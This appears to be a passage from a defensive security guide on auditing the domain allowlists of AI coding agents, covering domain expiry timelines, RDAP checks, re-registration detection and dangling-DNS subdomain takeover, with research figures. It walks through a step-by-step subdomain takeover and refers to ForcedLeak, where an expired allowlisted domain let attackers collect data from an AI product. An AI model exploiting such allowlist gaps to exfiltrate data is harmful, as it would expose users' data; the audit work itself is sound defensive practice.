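GitHub also lists more old names. Two of them, `binstar.org` and `conda.binstar.org`, come from an earlier name of Anaconda's package service, and ten are hosts for checking certificates under the Symantec, GeoTrust, Thawte and VeriSign brands. In 2017, DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business, which included the other three brands' certificates. This was an ordinary sale, and no registration lapsed.

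Unnecessary names can stay on these lists even while the vendor is updating them. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic added several names, including `maven.google.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, but kept `jcenter.bintray.com` and `continuum.io`. Developers will ask for a missing name if they need it, but an unnecessary name causes no trouble until its domain changes hands.

### What to record for each entry

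The lists contain little besides names, so the inventory has to add the other details about each entry. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, for its research tool Claude Science, is a good model because many of its entries have a "Purpose" and a "Required when" column. For example, the app needs `api.elsevier.com` only if a user has stored a key for that publisher. A later reviewer can use the second column to decide when to remove an entry. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, for another agent sandbox, adds the port, the type of access and the programs that may connect. One entry gives Claude Code and GitHub's command-line tool read-only access to `api.github.com`, and a separate entry lets Python and its package installers connect to the same host.

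For an audit of expired and dangling domains, a shorter record is enough. This one covers JCenter in a company's Codex environment:

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Exact name or wildcard | `jcenter.bintray.com`, no wildcard |
| List and matching rule | Codex, "Common dependencies"; probably includes subdomains |
| Purpose | Java packages for old projects |
| Owner at the time of listing | JFrog |
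| Date added | Unknown, June 2025 at the earliest |
| Permitted methods | All, unless the environment allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
| Person responsible | The engineer who chose the preset for this environment |

A later auditor needs the owner and the date to notice that a domain has changed hands, and these fields are the hardest to fill in afterwards. If the list is in a file under version control, as in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the file's history shows who added each name and when. For a vendor's preset, dated copies of the documentation at least show that a name was already there by a certain date. For names on a settings page, the auditor may have to ask the people who use the page. If nobody can explain what an entry is for, the auditor should record that, because nobody is likely to notice when that domain expires.

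The person responsible has to be able to change which domains the product trusts. Customers cannot edit OpenAI's preset list, but they can choose an empty list and add only the domains a project needs. GitHub lets customers turn off its recommended list, and Anthropic has a checkbox to exclude its default list.

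## Checking whether a listed domain has expired or changed hands

After finishing the inventory, an auditor has to check whether each domain still has a valid registration and whether its holder is the party that the list's author meant to trust. Public registration data is usually enough to confirm the registration. It is less useful for confirming the holder because most records hide the registrant's name, so the auditor has to infer a change of owner from dates and technical details.

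### The calendar after a .com domain expires

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* gives owners of generic domains (such as `.com`, `.org` and `.net`) several chances to recover an expired name, so a `.com` domain does not go on sale the day after its registration runs out. Suppose the photo host from the earlier example registered `example.com` on 1 March 2014, paid for it until 1 March 2026 and then went out of business.

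The registrar has to send reminders about a month and about a week before the domain expires, and a third within five days after. Nobody at the photo host reads them, and a healthy company can miss them too. If its contact address is at the expired domain itself, `example.com`, the third reminder may bounce because the registrar has already cut off the domain's DNS.

On 1 March the registry automatically extends the registration by a year. This starts an "auto-renew grace period", in which the registrar can still delete the name and get its money back. ICANN says this period lasts 45 days, but that the registrar may delete the name before it ends. The table assumes that the registrar waits until the last day.

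| Date in 2026 | Days after expiry | Stage | Can the old owner recover the name? | Does the name work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Auto-renew grace period begins | Yes, by renewing | Often |
| 7 April | 37 | Latest date for the registrar to interrupt the owner's DNS | Yes, by renewing | No, or it leads to the registrar's own page |
| 15 April | 45 | Registrar deletes the name; redemption period begins | Yes, usually at a higher price | No |
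| 15 May | 75 | Pending delete | No | No |
| 20 May | 80 | Release | Only by registering it like anyone else | That depends on the new owner |

The 7 April date comes from a rule that the registrar must interrupt the owner's DNS for at least the last eight days in which the owner can still renew. The outage serves as a final warning, since somebody usually notices when a website goes down. Before that, the domain may keep working normally for 37 days. Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle* gives the same periods of 45, 30 and 5 days for generic domains.

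Eighty days is the slow case, because a registrar may delete a name as soon as it expires. Only the redemption period and the five days of pending delete then remain, so `example.com` could be on sale on 5 April, 35 days after expiry.

A stranger can also get the domain without it being deleted first. According to Infoblox (2026), which runs DNS services for businesses, several registrars auction expiring names before they return to the registry. The buyer takes over the existing registration, which makes the date test below less reliable.

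Country-code domains follow their own registries' rules, and Infoblox warns that some have a shorter recovery period or none. Canada's registry, for example, publishes a list of names "to be released" and holds a short auction before the general release. `continuum.io`, the old Anaconda domain that OpenAI and Anthropic still allow, uses the country code of the British Indian Ocean Territory, so an auditor cannot assume the 80-day calendar applies to it.

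### Looking up the registration

The standard way to look up a domain's registration is the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), which replaced an older service called WHOIS. APNIC's *The current state of RDAP* (2026) reports that most generic registries and all their registrars were no longer required to run WHOIS as of 28 January 2025. By September 2025, 374 generic top-level domains (TLDs) no longer offered it. An audit script that relies on WHOIS will fail to look up domains under those TLDs, and will pass them if it treats a failed lookup as a clean result.

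The check has four steps:

1. Reduce the entry to its registrable domain with the Public Suffix List. `*.photos.example.com` becomes `example.com`.
2. Look up that domain in RDAP. ICANN's Lookup page handles one name at a time, and the service at `rdap.org` forwards a script's queries to the right registry.
3. Read the status values and the dates.
4. Compare the creation date with the date when someone added the entry.

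For `example.com` on 10 March 2026, nine days after expiry, the answer would include something like this:

```
"status": ["auto renew period"],
"events": [
  {"eventAction": "registration", "eventDate": "2014-03-01T00:00:00Z"},
  {"eventAction": "expiration",   "eventDate": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z"}
]
```

The `registration` event gives the creation date. The `expiration` date is misleading because the registry automatically extended the registration to March 2027, and nobody has paid for the extra year. If the registrar deletes the name in April, that date will no longer apply. An auditor who looks only for expiry dates in the past will miss the domain at this stage.

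The status is a better guide, though `auto renew period` can also appear after a renewal that the owner did pay for. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* lists the possible values, including the spellings that older tools use, such as `redemptionPeriod`. These are the ones that matter most here:

| RDAP result | State of the domain | Can a stranger register it now? |
|---|---|---|
| `active` | Registered, with nothing pending | No |
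| `add period` | Registered within the last few days | No, but a stranger may just have done so |
| `auto renew period` | Reached its expiry date recently; the owner may or may not have paid | No |
| `client hold`, `server hold` or `inactive` | Registered but switched off in the DNS, perhaps over non-payment or a dispute | No |
| `redemption period` | Deleted by the registrar; the owner has 30 days to restore it | No |
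| `pending delete` without `redemption period` | Past recovery | Within about five days |
| No record | Probably unregistered | Probably |

A domain with no registration record may still be unavailable, because registries withhold some names from registration. Searching for the name at a registrar usually shows whether it is available. A domain with the status `add period` is validly registered but still deserves attention, because the status means it was registered within the past few days, which is unexpected for a domain that has been on an allowlist for years.

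### Comparing the dates

Suppose the property company added `example.com` to its list on 10 June 2023. A creation date of 1 March 2014 fits, because it is earlier than the entry. If the photo host lets the registration expire and someone else registers the domain on 20 May 2026, the creation date changes to that day. The new date is almost three years later than the entry, so the registration that the company approved must have lapsed in the meantime.

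A later creation date is strong evidence that the domain was re-registered, but the new holder may be harmless, such as an original owner who lost the name and bought it back. `my-salesforce-cms.com` would probably still fail this test. A domain usually keeps its creation date when it is transferred, so Salesforce would have recovered a registration that still carried the date Noma created it.

For entries copied from older lists, it is better to compare the domain's creation date with a date when the trusted service was known to be running than with the date of the entry. OpenAI added `rubyforge.org` to its Codex preset in 2025 at the earliest, but RubyForge closed in May 2014. If a stranger had registered the domain in 2018, its creation date would come before OpenAI's entry, and the domain would pass a check against the entry date. For RubyForge, any creation date after May 2014 needs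 an explanation.

An old creation date is weaker evidence than a new one, because a domain keeps its date when it is sold or auctioned before deletion. If a stranger buys `example.com` at a registrar's auction in April 2026, the record will still show 1 March 2014. An auditor can look for other traces, such as a recent `last changed` event or new name servers, but companies also change these when they switch suppliers. IETF's *RFC 9083 RDAP JSON Responses* (2021), the technical standard for RDAP answers, defines a `transfer` event as a move from one registrar to another, which need not involve a new owner. It also defines a `reinstantiation` event, which would confirm that someone registered the name again after its removal. Registries may not publish this event, so its absence doesn't rule out re-registration.

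When the signs conflict for an important entry, the auditor may have to ask the company concerned whether it still holds the domain, using contact details that do not depend on that domain.

The date test also fails where the registry publishes no creation date, as is common under country codes. Only about 60% of country-code top-level domains have RDAP at all, by APNIC's count. The fallback is DNS history, and Lever, Walls and colleagues, in *Domain-Z* (2016), turned it into an algorithm called Alembic. It uses passive DNS, which is a record of past lookups collected from networks. For each date it compares, say, the seven days before with the seven days after, and gives a score from zero to one on three points:

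- how much the set of server addresses changed
- how much the number of lookups changed
- whether the domain's SOA record, which names its main name server and an administrator's email address, changed

The domain most likely changed owners on the dates with the highest totals. A company that moves all its hosting at once could also produce a high total, so the dates Alembic lists still need to be investigated.

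### When the DNS gives the wrong impression

A DNS lookup is a poor way to check whether a domain has expired or changed hands, though many people use it. The lookup can return an address after the domain has expired or been sold, and it can return none while the original owner still holds the registration.

A domain may still be registered even if the lookup fails. Lever and colleagues note that the error means only that there are no records, so they confirmed expired names through a domain reseller's account with direct access to the registry. As the status table shows, a domain on hold or in redemption does not resolve, but no outsider can register it. A single host such as `cdn.example.com` can also disappear while `example.com` still works.

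A successful lookup is weak evidence that a domain still belongs to its original owner, because it can lead to a stranger's server. Someone who buys a domain to collect data from an AI product has good reason to make it work, as Noma did with the domain it bought for $5. A script that flags only domains that fail to resolve will therefore miss those that a new owner has put back into use.

Even people who know a domain well can misread these signs. In April 2009, visitors to `rubyonrails.org`, the site of the web framework Ruby on Rails, found a page of advertisements, although the project was active and popular. The domain is now on OpenAI's list for Codex. In Zhan's forum thread, *Can u visit rubyonrails.org*, one user replied that someone had poached the name, and another asked for the server's IP address to reach the site without the DNS. Chris (2009) started a second thread, suspecting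 that a domain squatter had taken the name.

A reply in that thread included the WHOIS record, which its poster took as proof of cybersquatting:

| Field | Date |
|---|---|
| Created | 19 April 2004 |
| Last updated | 23 April 2009 |
| Expires | 19 April 2010 |

The dates suggest something less serious. If a stranger had registered the name after its deletion, the creation date would have been in 2009. The expiry date had already moved to 2010, as it does when a registry extends a registration automatically, and the update came four days after the anniversary. Most likely the renewal had failed and the registrar had put up its own page during the grace period. This fits the explanation from the project's founder, David Heinemeier Hansson, quoted in the same thread. He blamed the registration service for parking the domain and complained that it had made such a mistake before.

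If nobody had noticed, the domain name could have gone on sale. Users noticed the advertisements within days because so many of them visited the site. Few people visit a host that serves only images or packages, and nobody visits a domain because it is on an allowlist, so an expiry there could go unnoticed for longer.

When a domain has several name servers, losing some of them can also fail to cause a noticeable outage. Benedictine University in the United States used `ben.edu`, and some of its name servers were under another company's domain, `bobbroadband.com`. Lever and colleagues report that this domain expired in 2012. The university's other name servers kept answering, so the interruption, which should have been a warning, went unnoticed. A search-engine marketing company then bought the expired domain and answered every query for `ben.edu` with the address of an advertising site.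 Visitors reached that site only when their lookup went to one of the name servers under the expired domain, and the university's email was at risk in the same way.

The registration of `ben.edu` was valid throughout. An auditor can catch such a case by finding the registrable domain of each name server in the RDAP record and of any CNAME target, then checking whether those domains have also expired or changed hands.

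### Websites that load scripts from lapsed domains

In 2012, web researchers measured a problem similar to stale allowlist entries. Many websites load JavaScript from other companies' servers, and their pages keep requesting a script after its domain expires. Whoever registers the domain next can respond with their own code, which then runs in visitors' browsers.

Nick Nikiforakis and colleagues checked whether the 10,000 most popular websites loaded scripts from domains that anyone could register. Their crawl covered more than 3.3 million pages, with scripts from 20,225 remote hosts, according to *Sandboxing Javascript* by Desmet and Nikiforakis. The team excluded script suppliers that were among the million most popular sites, which left 4,225 domains. They looked up each domain in the DNS, searched WHOIS for those that did not resolve, and tried to register a name when WHOIS had no answer.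 Fifty-six domains were open to registration, and 47 of the 10,000 websites loaded scripts from them. Six of the 56 were typing errors by developers, not expired suppliers.

The researchers registered two of the expired names and logged the requests for 15 days. `blogtools.us`, once part of a service for creating news feeds, received 80,466 visits through pages on 24 domains, including a site that tracks the price of gold. `hbotapadmin.com` received 4,615 visits, all through sites belonging to the television network HBO, which had owned the name until its registration expired in July 2010.

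They also registered `googlesyndicatio.com`, a misspelling of a Google advertising domain, and logged 163,188 visitors from 1,185 domains over 15 days. Nearly half of these domains were Brazilian blogs with the same snippet of code, which the bloggers seem to have copied from one another.

Forty-seven sites out of 10,000 is 0.47 per cent, but the method was bound to undercount. The first lookup excluded every domain that resolved, including any lapsed domain that a stranger had already registered and put a server on. The study therefore measured only how many lapsed domains were still available to register.

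It also measured scripts, not allowlists. The rate for allowlists could be higher because an unused entry causes no errors, whereas a missing script causes one on every visit.

### What new owners did with expired names

*Domain-Z* looked for signs that domains had been abused after they expired. In it, Lever and colleagues introduced the term "residual trust" and blamed it for problems that other researchers had treated as unrelated, from hijacked email accounts to malicious software updates. They gathered about 179 million domains that expired between November 2008 and July 2015, mostly by comparing successive copies of the registries' lists of active names. They then compared these with eight public blacklists and with the domains that malware contacted in test environments.

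| Sign of abuse | Domains in the dataset | Expired first, sign of abuse later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a public blacklist | 320,009 | 27,758 | 8.7% |
| Contacted by malware | 6,112,964 | 238,279 | 3.9% |

The blacklist figure is more reliable because malware also contacts harmless domains. Only 1.4% of the expired domains that malware contacted ever appeared on a blacklist. The paper calls such contact an indicator of abuse rather than a guarantee, although its abstract describes all 238,279 of these domains as maliciously re-registered.

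Domains that ended up on a blacklist were listed an average of 692 days after they expired. A clean result from a reputation service is therefore weak evidence that a domain is safe if it recently changed hands. Lever and colleagues add that harmless domains often stay on whitelists (allowlists) after changing owners because the change is so hard to detect.

One of their cases resembles the lists that coding agents use. An unofficial source of Debian Linux packages at `debian-multimedia.org` moved to a new name after discussions with the Debian project. The old domain expired, and someone unknown to the project registered it. Many users' computers still listed the address as a package source, so the new owner could have offered them software updates. Signatures on Debian packages would have exposed a forgery, but some users ignore the warnings, and Debian's maintainers had to ask people to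 remove the address by hand.

Lever and colleagues also inspected about 40,000 browser plugins from Mozilla's store. Among the sites the plugins contacted and the developers' contact details, they found 159 expired domains that anyone could have registered immediately.

### The market for expired names

Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations of expired domains a day under generic top-level domains in the first half of 2026, almost 20% of all new registrations there. Including the country-code domains it could observe, the average was about 65,000 a day. The real number of lapsed domains that get new owners is higher, because both figures leave out domains that changed owner before deletion and many country-code registries do not publish the dates needed for such counts.

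Specialised services watch for names that are about to be released and try to register them immediately. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016) found that buyers sometimes succeeded in under a second. A company that has missed the redemption period can't count on getting an attractive name back at the normal price.

Infoblox lost a domain it had used internally. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it, and Infoblox declined. Its researchers point out that such domains are easy to lose because nobody outside the company visits them and nobody notices right away when they stop working.

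Most buyers are probably not criminals. They include investors who hope to resell a name and security researchers who want to prevent its misuse. Infoblox could not determine how many of the roughly 50,000 daily purchases were made by people who meant to use the names, because an investor's holding page and an ordinary website can look the same in the data.

Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes a group that Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, which has more than 10,000 domains and runs illegal sports streaming, promotes gambling and controls malware. Not all of the domains are expired ones, because some are imitations of the group's own streaming brands. The expired ones include domains that once belonged to General Electric and to a company that made tools for Sony PlayStation developers.

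The $7 million in the title is an estimate. Infoblox extrapolated it from about 160 of the expired domains, whose prices it could find. Those came to more than $430,000, or roughly $2,700 per domain. The estimate is too high if the domains with traceable prices were more expensive than the rest. The group was using half of its purchases within about five days and 94% within two weeks.

Most of the purchases with known prices went through GoDaddy, a registrar that auctions expiring names. Some of these domains probably kept their original creation dates, and the date test would pass those.

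Residual trust in a domain can last for years. The group bought `veinteractive.com`, which had belonged to Ve Interactive, a British advertising technology company that collapsed in 2017. Thousands of other companies' websites still send requests to the domain every day.

An expired domain can also stay unregistered for years before someone takes it. Infoblox describes a domain that had delivered content for a marketing service and expired after a larger company bought the business. Major media sites kept their links to it, which returned nothing for years. In February 2026 another group registered the domain and began sending those sites' visitors to malware. An unregistered domain on an allowlist is therefore still a risk, even if no one has claimed it for years.

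### EchoLoc: finding re-registered domains in company traffic

Most companies do not know which expired domains their systems still contact. *Echoes of the Past*, by Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, describes EchoLoc, a system that looks for these domains in the DNS traffic of Infoblox's customers. EchoLoc ran for 32 days from 11 July 2025.

EchoLoc compares each newly registered domain with past WHOIS records. If a past record shows an earlier creation date, it labels the domain as re-registered. It treats the holder as new, because owners have so many chances to renew that few would let a name lapse and then buy it back. It then checks whether any customer has looked up the domain since the re-registration, and sets aside names that Infoblox already lists as malicious.

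For the remaining domains, EchoLoc takes a screenshot and a copy of the page's code. It groups sites that look alike so that one verdict can cover the whole group, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how dangerous each page seems. A conventional classifier then combines those scores with features of the page, such as words like "casino" or an excessive number of embedded frames, and classifies the site as malicious or not. The team trained the classifier on 2,000 domains that a security professional had labelled by hand.

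In tests it was right 98.1% of the time. Of the sites it flagged, 95% were malicious (precision), and it found 95% of the malicious sites (recall). GPT-4o's output alone had a precision of 84%, so about one flag in six was false.

| Stage | Domains |
|---|---|
| Re-registered during the 32 days | 1.5 million |
| Looked up by at least one customer | 66,000 |
| Not yet on Infoblox's lists | 23,000 |
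| Newly classified as malicious | 3,841 |
| Malicious in total, with those already listed | 9,171 |

EchoLoc's 1.5 million re-registrations come to about 46,600 a day, close to Infoblox's later count. But EchoLoc reports that re-registrations are 1% of 144.6 million registrations, while Infoblox reports almost 20%. EchoLoc's total would mean 4.5 million new registrations a day, compared with roughly 250,000 a day under generic domains by Infoblox's figures. EchoLoc's total probably includes registration records of every kind, so Infoblox's 20% is more plausible.

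The busiest malicious domain in the study was `netdna-ssl.com`, which had belonged to a content delivery network, a service that hosts images and scripts for other companies' websites. After someone re-registered the domain, it redirected visitors to a site for unauthorised downloads from social media. Before and after the change of owner combined, 1,121 customers looked up names under it, and the study counted 15,225 different subdomains. Websites that used the network would have had good reason to list the domain in their CSP, quite possibly as a wildcard entry.

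The researchers use "malicious" broadly in this study. They treated gambling as high-risk, and GPT-4o classified 3,039 of the 3,841 newly found sites as gambling. But a domain that EchoLoc calls benign may still be dangerous on an allowlist. In ForcedLeak, the server that received customer data only had to log requests for an image, so it did not need a web page. EchoLoc discards a domain if it finds no content on two attempts a week apart.

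For an allowlist, the first stage of EchoLoc is more useful than the classifier. A company can run that stage itself, without Infoblox's traffic data, by saving the creation date of every domain on its list and checking whether any date has changed. It should investigate any domain whose date has changed, whatever the new owner's website looks like.

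## Checking for subdomains an outsider can claim

A domain can pass every registration check while one of its subdomains leads to a stranger's server. This can happen when the subdomain has a dangling DNS record, which points to an abandoned resource. Many dangling records are harmless. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a record is safe as long as nobody except the domain's owner can control the abandoned resource. An auditor therefore has to find the dangling records under a listed domain and then work out which ones an outsider could use.

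### What the outsider has to obtain

| Dangling record | What the outsider must obtain | What the outsider then controls |
|---|---|---|
| CNAME to a deleted cloud service | An account at the provider and the same resource name | Whatever that one subdomain serves |
| A record to a released cloud address | A rented server that happens to get the same address | The whole server, for every name that points to the address |
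| NS record to an abandoned or expired name server | The name server's expired domain, or the abandoned account at the DNS host | Every name in the branch, including new ones |

A dangling CNAME is usually the easiest record to exploit. Many cloud services let customers choose the name of a resource, so an outsider can read the name from the CNAME and request it. How much control the outsider gains depends on the service. A storage service such as Amazon's S3 only serves files, while a web app lets the customer run programs and read each request in full, as Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues explain in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024).

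To take over an A record, an outsider has to keep renting and releasing servers until the provider assigns them the address in the record, because providers assign addresses at random from a large pool. *All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (Liu, Hao and Wang, 2016) showed that this was practical.

An NS record can dangle in two ways. The name server's own domain may expire, as happened to Benedictine University. Or the owner may close its account at a DNS host but leave the host's name servers in its records. An outsider may then be able to open an account there and set up the same domain, which Infoblox calls a "Sitting Ducks" attack. According to Infoblox's *Who Knew?* (2024), more than a dozen criminal groups with Russian links were using this attack. Even one bad name server among several is dangerous. Unit 42 warns that attackers can force lookups to use it, for example by flooding the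 others with traffic.

If the dangling NS records belong to `example.com` itself, the outsider controls the bare domain as well as its subdomains. A narrow allowlist entry then gives no protection, even though the photo host still holds the registration.

### A takeover step by step

The takeover of `promo.example.com`, left over from the photo host's old promotion, goes like this:

1. The photo host creates a web app called `promo-flats`, and the cloud provider gives it the address `promo-flats.cloudhost.example`.
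2. The photo host adds a CNAME from `promo.example.com` to that address and tells the provider to accept requests for the new name.
3. The promotion ends. An employee deletes the app but not the CNAME, and the name `promo-flats` becomes available again.
4. An outsider looks up `promo.example.com` and sees where it points. They open an account at the provider, create an app called `promo-flats` and attach `promo.example.com` to it.
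5. The provider now sends every request for `promo.example.com` to the outsider's app.

Between steps 3 and 4, a DNS lookup might return this:

```
promo.example.com.               CNAME  promo-flats.cloudhost.example.
promo-flats.cloudhost.example.   A      203.0.113.20
```

The DNS lookup succeeds because the address belongs to a server that the provider shares among many customers. The problem appears only when a web request returns the provider's error page for a site that does not exist.

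The outsider can usually get a certificate too, because certificate authorities accept control of the web server as proof of control of the name. If the property company's policy allows `*.example.com`, the door-code attack works through this subdomain.

The provider can prevent this at step 4 by requiring a TXT record (a DNS record that holds text) containing a code it gives each customer. The outsider cannot add this record because the photo host still manages the DNS for `example.com`. Microsoft's cloud service Azure supports such a record, named `asuid`.

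*Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* (Portal and Burton, 2025) describes a real takeover that followed the same steps. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a subdomain, `ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov`, with a CNAME record pointing to `ahbdotnetappwithsqldb.azurewebsites.net`. The CDC gave up the Azure app but kept the record. In February 2025, hundreds of web addresses on the subdomain appeared in search results, some advertising pornography.

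### How a wildcard entry enlarges the audit

If a CSP lists `example.com`, the auditor has one hostname to check for dangling records, but `*.example.com` requires checking every subdomain the photo host has ever created, including forgotten test sites. The wildcard made little difference in ForcedLeak because the buyer owned the whole domain, but it decides whether the attack works when an outsider can claim only a subdomain. Some products, such as GitHub's coding agent, include subdomains automatically, so their plain entries need the same audit as wildcards.

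A domain can have thousands of subdomains. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) found about 26 million under the 50,000 most popular domains, an average of 520 each. The 1,229 `.edu` domains in the sample averaged 6,033. At least one subdomain was open to takeover at 7.32% of the `.edu` domains, 1.81% of the `.com` domains, and around 15% of the domains with more than 50,000 subdomains.

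Frieß and colleagues argue that the number of subdomains matters less to real attackers than how easy a name is to claim and how good the domain's reputation is. That fits the spammers they studied, who could pick victims from the whole web. Someone attacking an AI product can choose only from the domains on its allowlist, so for an auditor the number of subdomains is probably the better guide.

If the DNS itself contains a wildcard, an outsider may be able to claim a name that is not on any list of subdomains. Suppose the photo host has a DNS record for `*.example.com` that sends every undefined name to a website-building service. If the service does not check who owns the domain, an outsider could make up `gallery.example.com` and attach it to their own account. Squarcina and colleagues found faults in the ownership checks of 17 of the 21 services they could test.

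The same study measured how often a CSP allowed a subdomain that an outsider could claim. The team read the policies on the pages of websites with at least one such subdomain. Of 967 hosts whose policies limited which pages they could embed in a frame, 45 allowed a claimable subdomain. Another 619 had policies so loose that an attacker could have used any website. For scripts, the team found no policy that an attacker could bypass only by claiming a subdomain.

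These rates do not apply directly to AI products. The study did not measure image rules, which ForcedLeak exploited. It also covered only subdomains of the page's own site, while many domains on an AI product's allowlist belong to other companies.

### The check, for a domain's owner

**Listing the subdomains.** The photo host should first export its records from every DNS host it uses. It can then add names from passive DNS and from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that authorities issue. Guessing names from a word list works much less well. Liu and colleagues tried 20,000 words, and Squarcina and colleagues later found 13 times as many subdomains per domain, mostly from public sources. The photo host should also look up a random name such as `x7k2q9.example.com`. If it resolves, the DNS has a wildcard record.

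The owner has to **follow each record to its end** and check every target, because a CNAME may lead to another CNAME. Some chains end at a domain that anyone can register, which the registration check covers. Portal and Burton describe how `marthastewart.msn.com` pointed to the unregistered `msnmarthastewartsweeps.com`. A spammer registered that domain for a few dollars and could then send email as MSN. The owner also has to check the name servers of any subdomain it has delegated.

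**Match the end point to a provider.** The last name in the chain often identifies the service, and cloud companies publish their address ranges for chains that end in a bare address. Frieß and colleagues counted the hijacks they found at each service, and the most common endings are a good place to start:

| End of the chain | Service | Hijacks found |
|---|---|---|
| `azurewebsites.net` | Azure web apps | 6,288 |
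| `s3-website.<region>.amazonaws.com` | Amazon S3 websites | 2,227 |
| `cloudapp.net` and `<region>.cloudapp.azure.com` | Azure virtual servers | 1,965 |
| `trafficmanager.net` | Azure traffic routing | 1,468 |
| `azureedge.net` | Azure content delivery | 830 |
| `<region>.elasticbeanstalk.com` | Amazon web apps | 555 |
| `herokuapp.com` | Heroku web apps | 139 |

An allowlist entry can also name a cloud resource directly, as GitHub's entries for its storage accounts do. Such an entry has no CNAME to follow, and it becomes dangerous if other customers can claim the account's name. Software may keep using the name long after its owner has given it up. Network World's *AI transforms ‘dangling DNS’ into automated data exfiltration pipeline* (2026) reports that the security firm watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned S3 storage areas, which received eight million requests over two months, including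 some for software updates and JavaScript files.

**Confirming that the resource is unclaimed.** The photo host can look in its own cloud accounts for an app called `promo-flats`. If the app is not there, the CNAME is dangling, whatever a web request returns. A tester without access to the accounts has to interpret the provider's response. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports how content delivery networks (CDNs) responded after a customer had left. Fastly returned "Fastly error: unknown domain", while for Azure's network the target name no longer existed in the DNS.

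**Rule out false positives.** Most dangling records turn out to be useless to an attacker. Silent Push's *Welcome to Danglegeddon*, a 2026 project by a security company, began with 85,254 dangling records under about 12,500 domains. Only 16,544 were worth reviewing, and the company rated about 4,000 subdomains as ready for takeover. There are several common reasons for a false alarm:

- The server is live but ignores the test. When Frieß and colleagues tested cloud-hosted names, 72% answered a ping, a basic test of whether a machine responds, but 89% answered a web request for the specific name.
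- The provider will not give the name to anyone else, or it requires proof of ownership.
- The test relies on old information. Fastly fixed its weakness after Lin and colleagues reported it, so the error message from their study no longer proves that an outsider can take the name.

An outsider usually cannot claim a resource with a random-looking name, but there are exceptions. Lin and colleagues found two CDNs, Kuocai and Yundun, that generated the "random" name from the customer's domain, so anyone who entered the same domain got the same name.

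The opposite mistake is to pass a subdomain because it shows a normal page. The group that hijacked the CDC's subdomain also took over one under `honeywell.com` and put up a simple site about thermostats and smart home devices. An owner that compares each subdomain with a list of its own cloud resources would notice that it does not own the app serving the site.

### Checking a domain that belongs to someone else

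Most domains on an AI product's allowlist belong to other companies, so the auditor cannot export their DNS records or look in their cloud accounts. The auditor can still do much of the check from public sources by collecting subdomains from certificate logs, following each subdomain's chain of DNS records, identifying the provider and making an ordinary web request. This produces a list of subdomains that appear claimable, though it will probably miss some.

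Certificate logs can also point to an earlier takeover. A new certificate for one forgotten subdomain is suspicious if the owner normally uses a single certificate for many names. This is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary project can also need its own certificate.

An outsider can only be certain that a resource is claimable by claiming it, and an auditor should not do this without the domain owner's permission. Even a brief claim takes control of another organisation's hostname. Visitors' browsers may send the auditor login cookies that the site shares among its subdomains, and a mistake could interrupt a service that is still in use. An AI company's permission to test its own product does not cover other companies' domains on its allowlist.

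Researchers have set different limits on their checks. Squarcina and colleagues attached a few subdomains to a test account to rule out false positives, then released them immediately. They did not rent cloud servers to see which addresses they would get, because that could have disturbed the providers. Frieß and colleagues made at most two web requests per name in each check. Silent Push chose organisations with programmes that invite security reports, and says it assessed whether its four example targets were willing to be tested.

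An auditor can test the provider instead. Lin and colleagues opened two accounts at each CDN, one for the victim and one for the attacker. They set up a domain from the first account, deleted the service but left the DNS record, then tried to claim the domain from the second. An auditor can repeat this with a domain they own, if the provider's terms allow it. If the second account succeeds, a similar record under a listed domain is probably claimable too.

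The owner can settle any remaining doubt by checking its accounts, but the owner may be hard to reach. Squarcina and colleagues could not find a security contact for 62% of the affected domains, and asked their national computer emergency team to pass on the warnings.

### How many subdomains are open to takeover

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2016) | 10,000 popular domains, plus `.edu` and `.gov` domains | 467 exploitable records, in 277 popular domains and 52 `.edu` zones |
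| Squarcina and colleagues (2020) | 26 million subdomains of 50,000 popular domains | 1,520 vulnerable subdomains, under 887 domains |
| Lin and colleagues (2024) | 89 million subdomains of a million popular domains, checked for 45 CDNs | 1,449 dangling subdomains at CDNs that allowed takeover |
| Frieß and colleagues (2024) | 1.5 million cloud-hosted names, growing to 3.1 million over three years | 20,904 actual hijacks |

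The first three studies counted opportunities for takeover, while Frieß and colleagues counted actual takeovers. The totals are not evidence of a trend, because each team searched for different services in a different way. For example, Squarcina and colleagues tested for 31 services and Liu and colleagues tested for nine.

Squarcina and colleagues traced 83% of their 1,520 cases to services that the owner had stopped using, such as a blog or an online shop. The other 17% pointed to expired domains. They also found 187,498 names that pointed to apparently unused cloud addresses, which they called "potentially vulnerable". They judged an address unused if it did not answer a ping and an existing internet scan showed no open ports. Since live servers often ignore pings and can block scans, the true number of names pointing to unused addresses is probably lower.

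Lin and colleagues found 1,449 subdomains at risk of takeover, 244 of them under the 50,000 most popular domains. Their headline figure of 332,710 subdomains at risk is much larger because nearly all of those are exposed to a different abuse, in which an attacker disguises traffic as a visit to a well-known site. The team found that 19 of the 45 CDNs were open to takeover. Some providers fixed the problem after hearing from the team, but Baidu, Bunny, Cachefly and UCloud replied that customers are responsible for their own settings.

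### What hijackers have used them for

To find real hijacks, Frieß and colleagues downloaded the front page and site map of each name every week, starting in 2020. They looked for the same sudden change on sites with unrelated owners. One early sign was a page that read "Comming soon", misspelled the same way each time. They built signatures from such cases and used them to search for more.

The hijackers mostly wanted search traffic. About 75% of the pages contained search-engine spam, much of it for Indonesian gambling sites, which ranked higher because of the victim's reputation. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500. More than a third of the names stayed hijacked for over 65 days, and antivirus companies had flagged only 135 of the names.

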